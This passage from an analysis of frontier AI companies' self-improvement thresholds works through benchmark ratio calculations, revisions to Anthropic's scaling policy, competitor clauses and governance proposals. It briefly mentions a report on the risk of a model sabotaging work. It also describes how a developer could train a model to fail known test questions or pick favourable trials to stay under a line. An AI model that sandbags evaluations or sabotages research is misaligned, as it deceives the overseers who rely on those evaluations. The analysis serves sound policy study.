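|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times for 3 months | 0.75 | No | No |
| 5 times for 3 months | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 times for 1 year | 1 | Yes | No |
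| 4 times for 1 year | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 times for 2 years | 4 | Yes | No |

On speed and duration alone, Anthropic's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's. Three months at five times the normal speed and nine months at normal speed average exactly double the normal speed over the year. Any developer that crosses OpenAI's threshold therefore also crosses Anthropic's, unless it slows to below the normal pace for the rest of the year. But a developer could move at four times the normal speed indefinitely without crossing OpenAI's.

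Google's threshold can't be ranked against the other two because it uses the word "substantially" instead of a number. It would be the strictest of the three if "substantially" meant one and a half times, and the loosest if it meant ten times.

### A minimum based on benchmark scores

Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's threshold as the common minimum, because a model would need more advanced abilities to cross it. In their version, a model crosses the threshold if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. Google can accept this without changing its wording, and Anthropic can keep its stricter threshold.

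They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The main alternative was a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. By May 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, which made that measure less reliable.

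An auditor would compare a company's newest leading model with one of its own earlier leading models:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / (new date − earlier date)

The auditor then divides this by the company's trend. A ratio of at least 5 crosses the threshold, provided the two models are at least three months apart. If the company releases models more often than that, the auditor uses an earlier model for the comparison.

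The baseline trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. Otherwise, each acceleration would raise the baseline, and later models would have to speed up progress even more to stand out. If the rate of progress doubled every year and the auditor always compared it with the previous year's rate, the ratio would stay at 2, even though progress after three years would be eight times as fast as at the start.

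The choice between release dates and internal dates matters too, because a model can speed up research as soon as its developer starts using it internally, which may be long before release. A company could also delay a release to lower its measured rate. Anterola and colleagues would prefer internal dates for this reason, but an outsider could get those only through an audit.

### Claude Mythos Preview was over two and under five

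Anterola and colleagues applied the test to Claude Mythos Preview. They took the scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch's:

| Model | Date | Score on Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
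| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

The first two models, 357 days apart, give the trend. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview, so the comparison is with Opus 4.5:

- Trend: (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year
- Mythos Preview: (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year
- Ratio: 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview is well below the threshold under the common minimum. Under the strictest-applies rule, it is over the threshold on speed alone, because its ratio of 2.66 exceeds Anthropic's 2. The scores are approximate because Anterola and colleagues read them from a document. But even if every score were off by up to one point, the ratio would be between about 2.1 and 3.4, and neither result would change.

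Anthropic's threshold also includes a duration, which could reverse the conclusion. The fast period lasted 134 days, and progress had been slow before it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best score rose by 7 points in nine months, about half the trend rate. Over the 13 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, it rose by 23 points, or 20.6 a year, which is only 1.26 times the trend.

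Based on past scores, Anthropic had not doubled its progress over a full year. It could still have crossed its threshold if it expected the faster pace to continue. Doubling the trend over the year that began with Opus 4.5 required a gain of about 33 points, and Anthropic already had 16. Gaining the other 17 in the remaining 231 days would have required about 1.6 times the trend pace, which was slower than its recent pace.

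The threshold also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, which no benchmark score can show. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work.

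### The public index in late 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the public index. Epoch puts the trend for the best models at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two models come from different companies, so the gap between them doesn't measure how fast either company is improving. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than Astra and came out about 67 days later, which works out to 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend.

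OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, allows a proper comparison. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra level with Fable 5.2, so its score is about 174. That is a gain of 5 points in 75 days, or about 24 points a year, which is 1.7 times the trend.

This ratio is below both numerical thresholds, but only the result for the fivefold threshold is secure. If the gain were 6 points instead of 5, the ratio would be 2.1. The baseline also favors OpenAI, because a trend that starts in September 2024 may already include some acceleration. If the older trend were 10 points a year, the ratio would be 2.4. It would reach 5 only if the older trend were below 5 points a year.

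The 75-day gap is also shorter than the common minimum, so an auditor would have to use an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 came out 131 days before GPT-6.2. At five times the trend, OpenAI would have gained 25 points in that time, so the best GPT-5.6 model would have had to score 149 or less.

OpenAI's version of the index makes such a jump look unlikely. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic's trend is also 16.4, but this is a coincidence because the two companies use different scales.

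Anthropic's 161 for Mythos Preview isn't on the public scale either, so it can't be meaningfully subtracted from Fable 5.2's 174. On that scale, Fable 5.2 would have doubled the trend over a year if Anthropic's best score in November 2025 was 146 or less. It would have crossed the common minimum if the company's best score in early August 2026 was 156 or less.

Even a high ratio for Anthropic might have an ordinary explanation. thezvi points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on this index, so some of its faster progress may come from catching up and from having more resources. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found.

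### How much of the speed comes from AI

All three companies' thresholds require that AI contributed to the acceleration, but the calculation proposed for the common minimum doesn't test this. If a company opened a huge new data centre and trained a much larger model, its score could jump without any help from AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving faster on tests of AI research, and whether the company has suddenly used more compute. They also argue that a fivefold acceleration would justify more safeguards whatever the cause, since defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model.

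OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides the most detailed published evidence on AI's contribution. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models.

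According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some researchers who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an AI agent.

The amount of work agents do is a poor measure of how much they speed up progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would have been equivalent to having about four times the human workforce. But experiments also need computing power, and extra researchers get in each other's way. Suppose the speed of progress rises only with the square root of research labour. Four times the labour would then double the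 speed, and a fivefold speed-up would take 25 times the labour. In practice, an agent's day is worth less than a person's, because agents fail at more than half of even the shorter tasks.

OpenAI's lower tier for self-improvement, High, is based on what a model can do, so a model can reach it without a measured jump in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists none of the GPT-5.6 models released in July as High in this category. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was High by November, was the first model at that tier that OpenAI had released to outsiders. OpenAI's tests for the tier included finding the cause of failed experiments and reducing the time needed to train a small language model.

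### Whether five times is too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold threshold allows far too much progress. The essay estimates that if "several months" means six, and speed jumps straight from normal to five times normal, about three years of progress would occur before the threshold took effect. The exact figure is 2.5 years, two more than at normal speed. But speed would probably rise gradually, and a steady climb to five times normal over a year would add another three years of progress.

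The speed of progress when a developer crosses the threshold is an even better reason to worry. If a company needs three months to investigate and respond, it will make six months of normal progress in that time at double speed, but 15 months at five times normal speed. According to the essay, a developer that reached five times normal speed would probably soon reach ten or twenty times.

The common minimum has an additional delay, because the gains an auditor measures in a new model came from earlier research by people and older models. The new model may then speed up research further. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test is backward-looking and see this as a reason every company should be able to accept it.

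But a lower threshold is harder to measure. At the public trend of 14 points a year, a company normally gains 3.5 points in three months. Doubling that gives 7 points, and a convenient release date or a few unusual benchmarks could produce the extra 3.5. Fivefold progress gives 17.5 points, which is 14 above the trend and would be hard to mistake for chance. An auditor would need about a year to detect a doubling with similar confidence, because the company would take that long to get 14 points ahead. The essay cites an estimate of algorithmic progress whose 95% confidence interval spans a factor of about three. An error of that size would hide a doubling but probably not a fivefold increase.

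The essay's other complaints are more about OpenAI's wording than the number five. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months count as several. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was also the only tracked risk that no outside organisation had evaluated. The common minimum fixes much of this because it has a formula and a fixed duration, and outsiders can calculate the result from public scores.

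The essay instead proposes stopping development when a model can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate, as judged by an independent body. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This rule would limit what a model can do, so nobody would have to calculate a trend. But it relies on METR's measure, which already had too few difficult tasks to test the best models.

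Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tasks with clear right answers are easier for AI than ordinary research work. Naam found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's measure. Anterola and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that an index only has to track the rate of change, not the level of ability. That works if benchmark scores and real ability rise together, but if scores rise faster, as Naam believes, a threshold based on an index would take effect too early, partly offsetting the delay in the common minimum.

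OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It would be a risky basis for a threshold stated as a multiple. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most progress in that period came from later stages of training. The scores have improved greatly since. A trend based on the flat years would be close to zero, so almost any later improvement would be more than five times as fast.

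### What a common minimum would add

A fivefold minimum wouldn't have restricted Mythos Preview or, as far as the scores show, GPT-6.2 Astra. But a regulator could start checking it now, while a stricter shared rule would first require agreement on how to separate AI's contribution from other causes. The fivefold minimum might also make companies less likely to weaken their safeguards in response to competitors. The essay points out that OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. If every developer had to meet the same minimum, OpenAI would have fewer occasions to use this exception.

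The common minimum would do harm if companies began to treat it as sufficient. Anthropic could then face pressure to replace its twofold threshold with the fivefold one that its competitors use. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish their measured ratio for every leading model, even when it is far below five. Under such a law, outsiders would have seen the 2.66 ratio for Mythos Preview and could have asked Anthropic to explain it.

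Shared measurements have some support, but there is less agreement on enforcement. In September, Kahn reported that Pachocki wanted the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. Later that month, OpenAI proposed international standards that would include common measures of progress towards self-improvement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI did not intend these standards as a licensing system or a mandatory check before release, and national governments would decide whether to make them law.

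A regulator should also consider what happens when a company crosses a threshold in deciding where to set it. OpenAI's fivefold threshold requires the company to stop development, so a false alarm would be very expensive. An outside investigation costs much less, so a smaller speedup could trigger it. A regulator could require an investigation when a company's progress doubles over a year, and reserve the halt for progress at five times the trend over three months. Development would continue while investigators examined the company's compute, staff and use of agents to find out why progress had doubled.

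## Fixed lines and judgment: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock market debut, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own twofold threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, in which the company says it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

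A bright line fixes a threshold's measure, value and consequence in advance, as the compute laws mostly do. Anthropic started with a policy fairly close to this, then loosened the three parts at different times and for different reasons.

### Prescribed tests, 2023 to 2025

The first version defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the pause as covering both development and deployment. For testing, Anthropic required staff to use 1% of compute to bring out a model's full abilities, in addition to the fixed intervals and the sixfold buffer.

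These rules were precise enough for Anthropic to list its own breaches a year later. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. Tests in one subject weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible, but the list shows the advantage of fixed rules, since anyone who knows the deadline and the completion date can check whether a test was late.

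In October 2024 Anthropic stopped prescribing tests and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold itself, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought this ability required stronger safeguards.

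The consequence stayed fairly firm. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still tied deployment to the safeguards, as the Opus 4 decision showed. But if Anthropic couldn't immediately implement the safeguards it needed, it would reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime, and the company would decide what was acceptable.

Version 2.2 also made the safeguards easier to achieve. It no longer required security for models like Claude Opus 4 to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that its main biological scenario involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. That may well be right, but the change took effect on 14 May 2025, only eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under the new standard. Because Anthropic could change the requirement so soon before it applied,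 the requirement was less binding than a rule the company had no power to change.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced most of this structure. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

| Version | How Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold | What a crossing leads to |
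|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Prescribed tests at fixed intervals | Listed safeguards, with a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Safeguards defined by what they must achieve, required for deployment |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Analysis and argument in a public risk report | The company's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry |
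| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, with a narrower threshold for AI research | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic gives two reasons for the current approach, each supporting a different change. The first is that lists of controls written in advance proved "overly rigid", so the company prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The second is that if one developer pauses while competitors continue with weak protections, the world could end up less safe.

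The complaint about rigidity supports using judgment to choose safeguards, but not dropping an unconditional promise to have adequate ones. The argument from competition supports making that promise conditional on what others do, but the condition and the consequence could still be precise. Anthropic made both changes in the same rewrite, so the policy is now less specific and less binding.

Readers disagreed about how firm the old promise to pause had been. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about the rewrite, argued that the earlier text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause and had presented this as unconditional. The commenter added that Anthropic could have said the promise depended on competitors if it had always meant that. The 2023 text did allow Anthropic to loosen the policy in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments, and version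 2.2 had a footnote about reckless competitors. But a reader could reasonably have taken the pause as the rule and the footnote as a remote exception.

Besides the schedule for risk reports, version 3.4 still contains many fixed numbers. Each report must cover Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier, and at least 200 employees must see the full text. When the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These requirements are bright lines, but they govern reporting. About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

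The company also sets itself dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to find ways around its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had described its confidence in reaching this goal as moderate. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. So a soft goal can produce results, at least if the company already expected to reach it.

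### A threshold that changed as Anthropic approached it

The AI research threshold is the most quantitative in the current policy. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again in July, which made it harder to cross.

Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year on some index, but without help from AI its progress would now have slowed to 5. If AI keeps it at 10, progress is twice what it would otherwise have been, even though it hasn't sped up. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that rate was 10 points, the company would have to reach 20. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

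The change makes sense given Anthropic's stated purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. The company adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a crossing, but outsiders would have had less reason to wonder about this if someone else had controlled the definition.

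Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked as if it had been.

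METR's wider investigation estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. If the policy had required a halt at exactly 2, a decision worth billions of dollars would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2.00, in an estimate that could be off by a third or more. Fixing a value in advance settles little if nobody can measure the quantity that precisely. The line still had some use, because it gave METR something specific to investigate and made Anthropic's answer newsworthy.

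Anthropic's decision in November to count expected progress was cautious in one respect, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models, and the filing omits the models' names and how much acceleration the company expects.

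The consequences of the crossing are also unclear. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those the company concludes have crossed the threshold for AI research. For example, if a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and publish comments. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The company could therefore be over the threshold while its newest released model isn't "highly capable". Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

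### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated the same choice as one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of law, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

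Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Someone who sets a speed limit has to study roads and accidents first. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a court would accept, and every court has to study the question again. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards are better for rare and varied ones.

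In a made-up example, a good capability test costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 to run, while a case-by-case investigation costs $500,000 to prepare and $1 million for each model. The test becomes cheaper overall at the fifth model. But if the test becomes outdated every year and a company releases three important models a year, the investigations cost $3.5 million a year and the tests $5.15 million. Anthropic's experience with quickly outdated tests is therefore an argument for judgment, though a weaker one if a regulator can spread the cost of one test over ten companies.

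Judgment also prevents absurd results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already meet the literal wording of one of its thresholds. A strict rule would have required the company to treat all of them as dangerous, including models that nobody was worried about. A company with discretion can apply the threshold according to its purpose and then correct the wording.

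The same freedom makes it easier for a company to explain away an inconvenient result, a temptation that Koessler and colleagues describe. A fixed line doesn't remove that temptation, but to act on it the company would have to change the line publicly.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that a court applies the standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company therefore writes the standard, acts under it and judges the result. Much of the case against relying on judgment is an objection to companies judging themselves in this way. Anthropic seems to agree, since it thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide whether every leading developer's safety arguments are good enough.

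Outside reviewers are a step in that direction, but they can only comment. Under the policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to assess the redactions. Even so, METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

### Staying just under a line

A fixed line also gives developers a reason to keep a model's score just below it. If a test consists of 50 known questions about viruses, a developer could train the model to fail those questions while it still answers similar ones. Removing dangerous material from the training data can also lower the score, but that may make the model safer, which is the purpose of the threshold. A tester can tell which method was used only by asking questions the developer hasn't seen.

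Changing the test is easier and needn't involve any dishonesty. Suppose a model's true uplift is 2.2, the line is 2, and each trial has an error of about 13%, as in the earlier biological example. A single trial will put the model below the line about 23% of the time. If the company runs three versions of the trial and has a plausible reason to prefer the lowest result, the chance rises to about 55%, and with five versions it is 73%.

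A regulator can limit this by requiring developers to register each trial beforehand and report every result. Letting developers use their own judgment doesn't solve the problem, because they can give an inconvenient result less weight instead of adjusting the test. Outsiders will find that harder to detect than a missing trial.

### If a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both take competitors' behaviour into account. In the footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

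The current policy has three commitments instead:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can.
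- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay if one close competitor has weak protections. For example, if four companies have highly capable models and three have excellent safeguards, the fourth company's weak safeguards release Anthropic from the second commitment. The first doesn't apply either, because the fourth company is a close competitor. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

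OpenAI's clause, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, works differently. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the reduction, and conclude that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

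That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the laxest developer, but it may not prevent much else. If three companies' safeguards scored 9, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the first two only had to stay above the third, both could drop to just over 3. The company with the weakest safeguards would then have set the effective threshold for everyone, even though the other two never changed the thresholds in their documents. The requirement not to increase overall risk could stop this, but only if OpenAI interprets it strictly.

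Anterola and colleagues see a common minimum as a way to relieve this pressure. They also quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework protects society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

In their defence, the companies argue that a careful developer does more good by staying in the race. Anthropic argues that if it stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a leading company can encourage others to improve their safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies often then became more interested in it.

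A simple calculation shows what this defence requires. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 1% chance, independently. With both active, the total risk is 10.9%. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 10%. Staying active therefore lowers the total risk only if it reduces the careless developer's risk to below about 9.1%. If the careful developer loosens its safeguards so that its own risk rises to 3%, the careless developer's risk must fall below about 7.2%. The more a company relies on the clause to weaken its protections, the more its presence must reduce the risk from other developers. Anthropic has published no estimate of that effect, which would be very hard to measure.

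Anthropic does make it harder to quietly justify a decision by pointing to competitors. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole poses a high level of risk, the report must also describe competitors' safeguards and what Anthropic has done to persuade governments to act.

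### Outside pressure for fixed lines

Some outsiders want to take these decisions away from the companies. The EU code of practice requires signatories to define tiers in advance, though they can choose the tiers themselves. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, goes further by asking governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

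The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, and some would be much easier to draw than others. A ban on giving an AI system control over nuclear launches concerns a decision by people, so nobody has to test a model to see whether a state has broken it. A ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission would need a test, a success rate and a rule for what help the model may have. It would face the same problems that led Anthropic to demote its own threshold for this ability.

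Independent ratings show that companies have voluntarily adopted few fixed lines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, as it stood before the 2026 rewrite, scored highest at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, mostly because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

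This seems to conflict with METR's count, cited by Anterola and colleagues, which found that nine of twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Both findings can be true, because a company can promise to stop if risk becomes unacceptable without defining "unacceptable". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and that it often isn't clear who would make the final decision.

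The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, accept that AI risk management is young and that their scoring involves judgment. They also rated written commitments, not what companies actually do. It may be more useful to compare frameworks with what companies have already shown to be possible. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. It would get 75% for governance, which includes having a senior risk officer and independent audits, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Clearer rules about who decides therefore seem achievable now, while good measurable triggers may need more research.

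### Fourteen days

Anthropic has since adopted a new fixed line, which it calls an experiment. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on improving future models. Anthropic must use some judgment to decide whether a model advances the frontier, but the 14-day period and the restriction are fixed and don't depend on competitors.

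Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If runaway self-improvement took six more generations of models, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total. The rule has more effect if generations become shorter, however. The table shows how much a wait would slow a company down if it made no progress at all in the meantime:

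| Time to produce the next model without a wait | Slowdown with a 14-day wait | Slowdown with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 75% |
| 14 days | 50% | 87% |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working. But the rule would still limit the company to about 26 generations a year, however capable its models became, and nobody would have to measure the speed of progress to enforce it.

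Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants legislation to include such limits, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It hasn't published a measure of what would satisfy it.
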